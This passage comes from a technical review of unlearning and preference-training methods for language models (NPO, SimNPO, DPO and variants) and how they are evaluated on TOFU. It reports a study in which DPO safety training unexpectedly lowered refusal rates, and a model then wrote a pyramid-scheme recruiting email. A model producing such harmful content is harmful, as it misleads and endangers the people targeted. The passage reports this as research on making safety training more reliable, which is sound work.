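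NPO's loss includes only the unwanted text, so its weight shrinks only when that text becomes less likely. DPO's weight can also shrink because the refusal has become more likely, even if the harmful answer's probability has barely changed. Because NPO's loss includes no preferred response, it gives no signal about what the model should write instead.

Measurements on language models show that NPO's weights fall rather abruptly. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that when the task was to remove 5% of TOFU, most weights were still close to 1 in the first epoch (one pass through the forget set). NPO therefore acted much like gradient ascent at first, and general ability dropped early. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) found that the average weight on Llama-2-7B fell to nearly zero soon after the first epoch. After that,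 neither the loss nor a measure of how easily one can extract the text changed much. The paper concludes that the weight amounts to early stopping and may leave unlearning incomplete.

### Long and short texts

The weight depends on the probability of the whole text, so a long text's log-probability can fall by many nats while each token's probability changes little. Suppose a text's log-probability has fallen by 50 nats, so that the weight is close to zero at a beta of 0.1. If the text has 100 tokens, the average fall is half a nat per token, which leaves about 61% of a token's former probability. If it has 10 tokens, the average fall is 5 nats, which leaves about 0.7%.

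| Length of text | Share of former probability kept per token, after a fall of 20 nats | After a fall of 50 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 14% | 0.7% |
| 100 tokens | 82% | 61% |
| 1,000 tokens | 98% | 95% |

These are geometric averages, so the tokens' probabilities need not fall evenly. As in the lock example, one token might account for the whole drop, and the weight would still be 0.013. Because the weight multiplies the gradient of the whole text, the push to lower probabilities would weaken for all 100 tokens, including those whose probabilities had not changed.

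This matters for harmful instructions, which can run to hundreds of tokens. NPO stops lowering the likelihood of the exact text once the model has become unlikely to produce it, whether training has erased the model's knowledge of the procedure it describes or only suppressed it.

Fan and colleagues derive a result that at first looks like the opposite, namely that NPO unlearns long answers faster than short ones. Both claims hold, at different times. At the start, a long answer gets a larger total push because every token contributes to its gradient. In their simplified model, the average log-probability per token of an answer with $n$ tokens has changed after training time $t$ by

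$$-\frac{1}{\beta n} \log(1 + 2\beta n^2 t)$$

At a beta of 0.1 and $t = 0.01$, tokens in a 100-token answer keep 74% of their probability, against 83% in a 10-token answer. A hundred times later, the long answer's tokens still keep 47%, while those of the short answer are down to 5%. A long answer starts falling sooner but also loses its push after a much smaller change per token. (The formula treats the per-token log-probability as linear in the model's weights, so it shows the pattern rather than actual rates.)

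### How quickly the model moves away

Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about the difference in speed for logistic regression, a far simpler model than a neural network. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers with a label of 0 or 1, and the model applies the sigmoid function to a weighted sum of those numbers. They assume that the forget set has $n \le d$ examples, that no example is a weighted sum of the others, and that the examples are nearly orthogonal, so an update for one hardly changes the model's score on another. They also assume that the inputs and starting weights have bounded size and that training uses plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$.

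Let $D_t$ be the distance the model has moved after $t$ steps. For gradient ascent,

$$C_1 \frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}} \;\le\; D_t \;\le\; C_2 \frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}}$$

and for NPO, with different constants and a step size of at most 1,

$$C_1 \sqrt{n}\, \log\!\left(1 + C_2 \frac{\eta t}{n}\right) \;\le\; D_t \;\le\; C_1 \sqrt{n}\, \log\!\left(1 + C_3 \frac{\eta t}{n}\right)$$

The distance gradient ascent moves the model grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the distance NPO moves it grows with the logarithm of that number. The proof relies on NPO's weight, which shrinks as the text becomes less likely. Once the text's log-likelihood has fallen by $s$ nats, the NPO push is roughly proportional to $e^{-\beta s}$, so each further drop of $1/\beta$ nats takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. If both methods begin at one nat per step and $\beta$ is 0.1, gradient ascent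 lowers the log-likelihood by 1,000 nats after 1,000 steps, while NPO lowers it by about 46. After 10,000 steps, the drops are 10,000 and about 69 nats.

The theorem is weaker evidence about language models than the phrase "exponentially slower" may suggest. It measures distance by the combined change in the model's scores on the forget examples, so it does not measure damage to anything else. The orthogonality condition removes most of the interference between examples, but natural-language texts share grammar, vocabulary and facts. Logarithmic growth also has no limit, so NPO would still move the model past the retrained one if training continued long enough.

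The optimizer also differs. The TOFU experiments used AdamW, which Zhang and colleagues note is insensitive to the overall scale of the loss. If the weights of all examples shrink together, AdamW may partly offset the resulting reduction in update size, much as RMSprop may do for DPO.

Another experiment went somewhat beyond the theorem's assumptions. A small classifier with 128 adjustable weights had to forget 200 examples, more than it had weights, and keep 1,000. With gradient ascent, the classifier's distance from the retrained model on the examples to be kept grew out of control over 2,000 steps, even when the loss also rewarded good predictions on those examples. With NPO and the same added reward, the distance grew slowly and then levelled off, although NPO's learning rate in the main setting was ten times that of gradient ascent. This makes it more plausible that the effect is general,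 but the model is still a two-class classifier.

### Why developers add a retain loss

The NPO loss contains no term for text outside the forget set, so developers usually add the prediction error on the retain set, with a strength $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

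With gradient ascent, the total loss can keep falling while the error on the retain set grows, as long as the unwanted text loses probability fast enough. NPO limits this because its loss has a lower bound. At a beta of 0.1, the NPO term can lower the total by at most 13.9 per example, so the total can't keep falling if the error on the retain set grows without limit.

NPO's slower drift does not by itself preserve a model. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, report that NPO without a retain loss reduced a model's general score on TOFU from 0.76 to 0.11. They suspected that NPO does harm by lowering the probability of every word in an unwanted answer, including common words used in other answers. To test this, they had ChatGPT mark the words that carried the unwanted information and applied NPO only to those. The general score still fell by 74%,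 and the common words became less likely even though the loss no longer targeted them.

Adding a retain loss to NPO preserves much more of the knowledge a model should keep, but the model also forgets less of what it should forget. Zhou and colleagues also used the News task of MUSE, a benchmark in which a model must forget a set of BBC articles. The score on questions about material to be kept was 54.6 before unlearning, zero after NPO alone, and 42.4 after NPO with a retain loss. The score on questions about the articles to be forgotten was also zero after NPO alone, but 45.0 with the retain loss, well above the retrained model's 31.7. Verbatim reproduction of the articles was zero in both cases, so the model trained with the retain loss no longer recited the articles but could still answer many questions about them.

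Forgetting and preserving general ability don't always conflict. When Zhang and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 5 while removing 10% of TOFU, general ability rose throughout, and forget quality rose until $\lambda$ reached 2, then declined. Forget quality is a statistical score that is high when the model's answers to forgotten questions resemble the retrained model's. A model that writes gibberish would therefore score badly, however little it remembered. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts, so the model gives a fluent wrong answer, as a retrained model would.

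The right strength depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 5 to remove half of TOFU and to 12 to remove 90%. A retain loss also protects only what its examples cover, directly or through shared weights. A developer who wants to remove instructions for making a toxin but keep ordinary chemistry would need to include ordinary chemistry in the retain set.

### SimNPO

Fan and colleagues argue that NPO should not measure forgetting relative to the reference model. For example, a model retrained without them might give two unwanted answers a log-probability of −50 each. The original model has memorized the first answer, which starts at −5, but the second already starts at −50. At a beta of 0.1, NPO's weight on each answer drops to 0.24 after its log-probability falls by 20 nats. The first answer is then at −25, still far too likely, and the second is at −70, though it needed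 no unlearning. Fan and colleagues call this problem reference model bias.

They tested it by training a starting model on only half of a TOFU forget set and then unlearning both halves. NPO's forget quality was 0.00 on the half the model had learned and 0.47 on the other half. They argue that NPO gives the memorized half less weight because its probability under the reference model is high. But the model starts out identical to the reference model, so every example begins with a weight of 1, as they say in a different argument. A simpler explanation is that the weights on both halves shrank after a similar drop in probability, and the memorized half needed to drop further.

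Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference model and divides the log-probability by the length of the text. It borrows both changes from SimPO, a similar simplification of DPO. Let $\bar{p}$ be the geometric average of the token probabilities, so that $\bar{p} = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$ for a text of $|y|$ tokens. In its default form the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\big[\log(1 + \bar{p}^{\,\beta})\big], \qquad W' = \frac{1}{|y|} \cdot \frac{2\bar{p}^{\,\beta}}{1 + \bar{p}^{\,\beta}}$$

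This is the NPO loss with $\bar{p}$ in place of $r$. The full version has a margin $\gamma$, which Fan and colleagues set to zero because larger values reduce general ability. *LACUNA* (2026) explains that SimNPO's weight depends on how likely the text is now, whereas NPO's depends on how much that likelihood has changed since training began.

The betas for NPO and SimNPO are on different scales. On the 5% task, Fan and colleagues searched between 0.05 and 0.2 for NPO and between 1.5 and 3.5 for SimNPO. At a SimNPO beta of 2.5, the weight before division by length is 0.87 when the average token probability is 0.9, 0.30 when it is 0.5, and 0.006 when it is 0.1. These values don't depend on the text's length. If the 100-token text from the earlier example starts with an average token probability of 0.9 and its total log-probability falls by 50 nats, SimNPO's weight falls to about 40% of its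 initial value, while NPO's falls to about 1%.

SimNPO thus keeps its weight from fading too early on long texts, but that weight still depends only on output probabilities, so it can vanish when a model merely avoids the text. High probability is also an imperfect sign of memorization. A predictable sentence can be likely under the retrained model too, and SimNPO will still lower its probability.

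SimNPO did better than NPO in the original experiments. On the 5% TOFU task, SimNPO scored 0.99 for forget quality and NPO scored 0.79, while general ability was almost the same at 0.58 and 0.57. In the half-trained test, SimNPO scored 0.70 on both halves. The largest gain in retained knowledge came in the task of forgetting the Harry Potter books, where SimNPO scored 48.3 and NPO scored 23.7. Fan and colleagues also report that SimNPO gives better resistance to relearning.

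Later work disagrees about how well these gains hold up. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) objects that SimNPO has no term to control how far the model moves from its starting point, and finds the model's general ability "starkly degraded" even with a retain loss. The missing reference model may explain part of this, though NPO's reference model only slows unlearning on the forget set and doesn't prevent changes on other text either. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that SimNPO with a retain loss forgot too little on MUSE News. They tested whether an outsider could detect that the articles were in the training data. A score of zero is ideal, negative scores indicate too little forgetting, and positive scores indicate too much. The model scored −100 before unlearning and −97 after. Fan and colleagues had reported +73 for SimNPO on the same test. The difference suggests that the outcome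 depends heavily on tuning.

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, gave eight methods 27 tuning trials each on TOFU and ranked SimNPO first. Their overall score is a harmonic mean, so one low component drags down the total:

| | Forgetting | Privacy | General ability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
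| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

NPO scored higher on forgetting, meaning that less of the material remained detectable. It scored lower on privacy, which measures how hard a model is to distinguish from the retrained one, because it had pushed the likelihood of the forgotten answers well below the retrained model's level. This is a fault if the aim is to hide that someone's data was in the training set, but it might not matter to a developer who wants to suppress instructions for a weapon. Dorna and colleagues warn that other scoring schemes produce very different rankings.

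A newer evaluation, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), separates the methods less sharply and puts NPO, SimNPO and DPO in the same class, which it labels "collateral-dominant".

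## Where the removed probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so when training makes one response less likely, others must become more likely. Neither the DPO loss nor the NPO loss has a term for the responses that gain probability.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a refusal, a harmful answer that appears in the training pair, and another harmful answer that doesn't. The table gives two invented results of DPO training.

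| | Refusal | Trained harmful answer | Untrained harmful answer | All harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Result A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Result B | 0.571 | 0.029 | 0.40 | 0.429 |

In both results, the log-probability of the refusal rises by 3.0 nats relative to that of the harmful answer used in training, so with beta at 0.1 the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.554. But the model goes from writing harmful text 70% of the time to 80% in result A and 43% in result B.

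Result A is a case of likelihood displacement, because the refusal became less likely while the loss improved. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### Experiments with one-word answers

Razin and colleagues looked for displacement in about the simplest case possible, with one training prompt and answers of a single token. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it. They fine-tuned three models for one pass over 1,000 such prompts, then gave each model 100 steps of DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, with beta at 0.1. They did this for ten prompts per pair of answers and discarded any run in which the loss rose at some step. These are the average results for two of the models:

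| Model | Training pair | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

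(The falls are between any two points in training, so a token may have gained probability first.)

Moving probability from "No" to "Yes" reverses the answer, while moving it from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless because the two tokens differ only in spelling. In the OLMo-1B runs that preferred "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps, but by step 25 "no" and "No" with a space in front had gained the most, and this was still true at step 100. The experiment is therefore good evidence that DPO can make the opposite answer more likely while the loss is falling, but weaker evidence that the increase lasts until training ends.

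Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to having many examples or tokens, or to the supervised fine-tuning that comes before DPO. Displacement still occurred when training used one prompt with one-token answers, which rules out the second explanation. It also occurred without the supervised stage, when Gemma-2B's probability for "Yes" fell from 0.86 to 0.28. IPO didn't reliably prevent displacement. When OLMo-1B was trained with IPO, its probability for "No" dropped from 0.88 to 0.01, and "Yes" was again among the tokens that gained probability.

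### The geometry of embeddings

Razin and colleagues begin their explanation with the last step of a language model's computation. The network turns the prompt and the text so far into a hidden embedding $h$, which is a list of numbers. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own list, the unembedding $W_z$. The token's score is the inner product $\langle W_z, h \rangle$, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

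For a pair of one-token answers, the DPO gradient moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. This movement changes the score of every token in the vocabulary in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

Subtracting the rejected answer's unembedding from the preferred answer's removes whatever the two have in common. Suppose, for illustration, that the unembeddings are (1, 0) for "No", which is preferred, (1, 1) for "Never", which is rejected, and (−1, −1) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, −1). Moving the hidden state by 3 in that direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers "Never" by 3 and raises "Yes" by 3. If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" were 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, they become 0.30, 0.001 and 0.70. The log-ratio of "No" to "Never" has risen by 3 nats, which lowers the loss, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

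Actual unembeddings have thousands of numbers, but the pattern is similar. In all six combinations of model and answer pair they measured, the part of the difference at right angles to the preferred token's unembedding was longer than the part along it. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the part at right angles had length 3.14 and the part along it had length 0.16. They also prove that the preferred token could not lose probability in this one-token case if training changed only the unembeddings and left the hidden embedding fixed.

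Longer responses add a second cause. The model computes a new hidden embedding before each token, and an update made at one embedding also affects predictions at similar ones. If two responses have similar hidden embeddings, a push against one of them tends to lower the other as well. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score measures this overlap:

$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h^w_k,\; \sum_{j} h^l_j \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h^w_k \Big\|^2$$

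Here $h^w_k$ is the hidden embedding just before the $k$-th token of the preferred response, and $h^l_j$ is the one just before the $j$-th token of the dispreferred response. The score sums the embeddings along each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. A higher score means more overlap between the responses, and the theory predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability.

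The prediction depends on strong simplifications. The theory treats each hidden embedding as separately adjustable, whereas in a real network they all depend on shared weights. It describes the change at one instant rather than over a whole training run. The exact expression also has a different coefficient for each pair of positions, but the CHES score sets them all to 1 because about 69% of them are positive.

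Despite this, the CHES score predicted displacement well in tests. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a general-purpose preference dataset by CHES score, took 512 pairs from each of five levels of the ranking, and trained a model on each group separately. The higher the group's score, the more probability its preferred responses lost, and in the lowest groups the preferred responses gained probability. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their last hidden embeddings, failed to predict displacement.

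### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

The same group then tested DPO on its usual safety task. They took 450 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should decline, and removed 15 that lacked human-labeled responses, leaving about 370 for training and 65 for testing. The model itself wrote two responses to each prompt. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. When both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one.

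One pass of DPO over these pairs made the models refuse less often. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates dropped similarly on the test prompts.

Both models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. The preferred response declined to write an email encouraging women to join, and the dispreferred response declined to help with a pyramid scheme. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the email. As with "No" and "Never", the two training responses meant nearly the same thing, and the opposite answer gained probability.

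Refusal rates dropped after training only on pairs of two refusals, and also after training only on pairs of two harmful answers.

The experiment was small, with about 12 updates, and the training and test prompts came from the same benchmark. The learning rate was also rather aggressive. It was the largest of five values that kept training stable, and five times the rate Rafailov and colleagues used. The experimenters don't claim that DPO generally does this, and they note that developers have used it successfully in many models. But a competing goal such as helpfulness can't explain the drop, because every prompt was unsafe and every mixed pair favored the refusal.

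### Filtering pairs or adding a supervised term

Two remedies follow from the theory. A developer can remove pairs whose responses are too similar, or add a supervised term that directly rewards a high probability for the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right]$$

In result A above, the refusal's log-probability fell by 0.41 nats and the DPO loss fell by 0.139. With $\lambda$ above about 0.34, the total loss would therefore rise, so result A would no longer count as an improvement, though result B still would.

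Razin and colleagues filtered the data by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, or about 18 pairs. They used a length-corrected version of the score because a long dispreferred response otherwise tends to get a high score whatever it contains. For comparison, they also trained on pairs of human-labeled refusals and harmful answers written by other models.

| Training | Change in preferred response, Gemma-2B-IT (nats) | Change in preferred response, Llama-3-8B-Instruct (nats) | Refusal rate |
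|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell |
| DPO with supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the supervised term |
| DPO on human-labeled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering the training pairs increased refusals more than adding the supervised term did, although the preferred responses still became much less likely. The probability presumably went to other refusals, so the displacement was mostly benign. A developer who monitored only the log-probability of the preferred responses would have wrongly chosen the supervised term over filtering. Filtering also leaves fewer pairs to train on, which could explain a smaller drop in refusals but not an increase.

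The human-labeled pairs, which resemble the usual safety data in pairing a clear refusal with a harmful answer, caused no displacement. That suggests the risk of displacement is greatest when a developer retrains a model that already refuses most requests. However, the runs on human-labeled pairs also used a learning rate five times lower, which may explain part of the difference.

Filtering also left at least 85% of the data unused, because the benefit disappeared when more than 15% of the pairs were kept.

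### The squeezing effect

Displacement can also occur when the two responses are quite different, if the dispreferred one is already unlikely. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Yi Ren (2025) analyzes how an update on one example changes a model's predictions on another. He splits this influence into three factors: how similarly the network treats the two examples, how the model turns scores into probabilities, and how far the prediction was from its target. He applies this analysis to gradient ascent and finds a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of already unlikely text moves probability toward the model's most likely output.

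The effect follows from softmax. A push against a token with probability $p$ lowers its score in proportion to $1 - p$, and raises the score of every other token in proportion to that token's own probability. The favorite therefore gets the largest increase. The table shows one large step (of size 2) on four tokens, treating each score as separately adjustable:

| Token | Before | After a push against D | After a push against A |
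|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.874 | 0.480 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.092 | 0.373 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.033 | 0.135 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.013 |

Pushing down token D, which had a probability of only 0.01, raised A's probability by 0.17, and nearly all of that gain came from B and C. Pushing down A, the most likely token, has the opposite effect and spreads probability over the other tokens.

If A is the start of a refusal, squeezing makes the model more likely to refuse. If A is the start of a harmful answer that isn't in the training data, squeezing makes the model more likely to give that answer.

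DPO is partly protected from squeezing. At the first token, both responses continue the same prompt, so the upward push on one and the downward push on the other have effects on the scores of all other tokens that cancel out. Once the responses diverge, the two pushes act in different contexts and no longer cancel, so squeezing can occur along the rest of the dispreferred response.

DPO's weight doesn't prevent this, because it starts at 0.5 even when the model would almost never write the dispreferred response. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) makes a similar objection and reproduces the redistribution in multiclass logistic regression, so the effect isn't specific to language models.

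### Responses sampled from the model itself

Preference datasets often contain responses written by people or other models, and the model being trained may assign very low probability to many of the dispreferred ones. When the dispreferred responses are sampled from the model itself, most of their tokens are reasonably likely, so pushing against them flattens the distribution, much like the push against A in the table.

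Sampling responses from the model is not enough to prevent displacement. The refusal experiment used such responses, and the refusal rate still collapsed. A model that usually refuses will mostly produce pairs of refusals, so sampling from it reduces squeezing but can make the paired responses more similar, which is the other cause of displacement. A developer would also have to discard the pairs that are too similar.

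The timing of the sampling also matters. Razin and colleagues sampled once, before training. Suppose the developer in the three-response example samples again after result A. The harmful answer that was not trained on now has a probability of 0.79 and the refusal 0.2, so about 32% of new pairs will contain both. In those pairs the harmful answer is the dispreferred response, so a second round of training can lower the probability it gained in the first, a correction that a fixed dataset does not allow.

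### Weakening the push on the dispreferred response

Several newer methods keep the DPO loss but reduce the influence of its dispreferred half. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, are concerned with pairs in which both responses are good. They multiply the dispreferred response's log-ratio by the gap $\Delta_r$ between the scores that a reward model gives the two responses, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

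$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MaPPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta R_w - \Delta_r\, \beta R_l\big)\right]$$

This is ordinary DPO when the gap is 1, but when the gap is near 0 it does little except push up the probability of the preferred response.

In one example, the prompt is a question about how many minutes a printer needs to print 200 pages at 17 pages a minute. Both responses correctly answer 12, and their rewards are 0.95 and 0.91.

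| | Preferred response (nats) | Dispreferred response (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −14.3 | −43.4 |
| After DPO | −121.5 | −443.2 |
| After MaPPO | −10.4 | −321.1 |

MaPPO kept the log-probability of the preferred response from falling. The log-probability of the dispreferred response still fell by 278 nats, although a gap of 0.04 should have reduced the direct downward push on it by 96%. Training on other pairs probably caused most of that fall by changing the shared weights.

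On Mistral-7B-Instruct, MaPPO raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from DPO's 18.2% to 30.6% and the Arena-Hard score from 14.2 to 18.4. Both benchmarks measure general helpfulness, not refusal. In safety training, the method should help most when both responses in a pair are refusals, where the reward gap is small. It would do much less for a refusal paired with a harmful answer, because a reward model that detects harm should give the two very different scores. In the three-response example, result A still lowers the loss whenever the gap is above 0.12.

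Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, address squeezing more directly. Their method, CW-DPO, multiplies the dispreferred response's log-ratio by

$$w = \sigma\left(\frac{\bar{\ell} - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log-probability per token of the dispreferred response, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ is a chosen threshold and $\tau$ sets how sharply the weight changes around it. The weight is near 1 for text the model might well write and near 0 for text it would almost never write. They also prefer dispreferred responses sampled from the model itself.

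On Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that handles images as well as text, CW-DPO scored 142.6 on a standard image captioning test, against 136.9 for DPO, and 74.6 on a test of college-level questions, against 71.1. These results don't isolate the effect of the new weight, because CW-DPO also changes the supervised stage before DPO, but separate tests with parts of the method removed show that the weight is the main source of the gains. The supervised stage is meant to keep the model from lowering the probability of dispreferred responses too early, but the formula in the paper does the reverse, penalizing the model when those responses are too likely.

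*Gradient-Gated DPO* applies the same principle to language models. It weakens the downward push only once a rejected response has become extremely unlikely, and keeps it otherwise because many rejected responses remain informative. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) gives some independent support for this caution. It separates the upward and downward parts of DPO and suggests that the downward part may help DPO generalize better than supervised fine-tuning. Removing that part altogether would avoid squeezing but might lose this benefit.

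None of these three methods has a result as directly relevant to harmful text as the refusal experiment, and the case for using them in safety training is mostly theoretical.

### What follows for NPO

All the measurements of displacement in this section come from losses that compare two responses. Applying them to NPO is an inference, though the algebra makes it a fairly strong one. NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, the case where squeezing occurs. NPO also has no preferred response whose upward push could cancel the effect on other tokens.

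For a single example trained with plain gradient descent, NPO's weight changes how fast the model moves but not the path it takes. Suppose each response in the three-response example is one token with its own adjustable score, and NPO is applied to the trained harmful answer. By the time that answer's probability has fallen from 0.30 to 0.01, the refusal's has fallen from 0.30 to about 0.28, and the untrained harmful answer's has risen from 0.40 to about 0.71. If training continues until the trained answer has lost 20 nats, the refusal's probability falls to about 0.0002. At a beta of 0.1, NPO's weight is then 0.24, so it slows training too late to protect the refusal. A real network shares parameters between responses and may behave quite differently, but nothing in the NPO loss favors the refusal.

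Squeezing should be mild at the start of unlearning if the model has memorized the text, because the push acts on likely tokens. It should be worse for harmful text that the model rarely wrote, because NPO initially gives both kinds of text a weight of 1. SimNPO should do better on the rarely written text because its weight, like CW-DPO's, starts small for unlikely text.

Where the probability goes also depends on which other words were already likely. In the lock example, NPO lowers the probability of "Insert". If "Place" was the next most likely word, the model may now begin with "Place the wrench" and give the same instructions in different words. In a task about invented authors, the next most likely word may be a wrong name, which is close to what a retrained model would write.

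Existing measurements of NPO give only indirect evidence of where the removed probability goes. Zhou and colleagues found that common words lost probability even when the loss didn't target them, so NPO does affect other text, but this finding doesn't identify which text gained probability. Adding a retain loss doesn't determine this either, because it has no term for the reply to a prompt from the forget set. A developer can instead specify the reply by using DPO with "I don't know" or a refusal as the preferred response, but the model may then give that reply to harmless questions too.

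## Experiments that score what the trained model writes

Researchers usually find out what training has changed by giving a model a set of prompts and scoring its answers. The original evidence for both DPO and NPO came from such tests.

### The first tests of DPO

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three writing tasks, using now outdated models of at most 6 billion weights. In the most controlled task, GPT-2-large continued the openings of film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which was higher for more positive continuations, and also labeled the preference pairs. Because they knew the true reward, they could compare how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence from the reference model.

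"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" reports 22 training runs that varied how strongly each method kept the model near its starting point. For DPO this setting was beta, which ranged from 0.05 to 5. For PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, it was a target KL divergence between 3 and 12. DPO gained the most reward at every level of divergence, even against a version of PPO that received the classifier's true scores. Both algorithms pursue the same objective, so DPO was better at optimizing it. Divergence doesn't stay this low on every task, and Song and colleagues measured much more of it in summarization.

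The dialogue test used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending in two responses, with the one people preferred labeled. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses and then applied DPO. GPT-4 compared the model's replies with the preferred responses in the test data. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on those responses. It also did at least as well as sampling 128 replies and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. They used this compute-heavy procedure as a stand-in for PPO because the public PPO model they tried never beat the base Pythia model. GPT-4 judged helpfulness, despite the dataset's name, so the result provides little evidence about harmful text.

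GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of forum posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. On those comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% to 70% of the time, depending on its instructions, and people agreed with each other 65% of the time. GPT-4 was therefore about as good a judge as another person, but DPO's four-point lead over PPO is small given how often the judges disagreed.

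DPO has since become a routine part of post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO as the common sequence, and the Tülu 3 models in Lambert's book follow it. This shows that developers find DPO useful for general preferences, but not how well it removes harmful answers, since a preference stage can mix safety data with pairs about accuracy, style and helpfulness.

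### How TOFU measures forgetting

Most tests of NPO use TOFU, a dataset for which Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. In a first draft, most of the invented authors were born between 1970 and 1980 and wrote books with words like "echoes" and "whispers" in the title, so the researchers fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the 4,000 pairs raised the word-overlap score between its answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98.

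The forgetting test doesn't score the model's own answers. It looks at which of several prepared answers the model finds more likely. One question asks what genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction, and a false one is romance. For each question $q$, there is a paraphrase $\tilde{a}$ of the correct answer and a set $A$ of five false answers in the same style. The truth ratio is

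$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat{a} \in A} P(\hat{a} \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

The exponents turn each answer's probability into a geometric average per token, so that length matters less. If the correct paraphrase averages 0.6 per token and the false answers average 0.3, the ratio is 0.5. If unlearning divides all of these averages by ten, the ratio is still 0.5, because the correct paraphrase still averages twice as much per token as the false answers. The ratio can also show when a model that has learned to say "I don't know" still gives the correct answer a higher probability than the false ones.

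Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the retrained model. For each possible value of the ratio, the test computes the share of questions whose ratio falls below it under each model, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Researchers usually count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. Over-forgetting lowers the p-value too, because a model that assigns the truth unusually low probability also differs from the retrained one.

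A high p-value only means that the test detected no difference, and with few questions it can miss a large one. The 1% TOFU forgetting task has 40 questions, so by the standard approximation a gap of up to about 0.30 goes undetected at the 0.05 level. For the 10% task, which has 400 questions, the limit is about 0.10. Scores from forget sets of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

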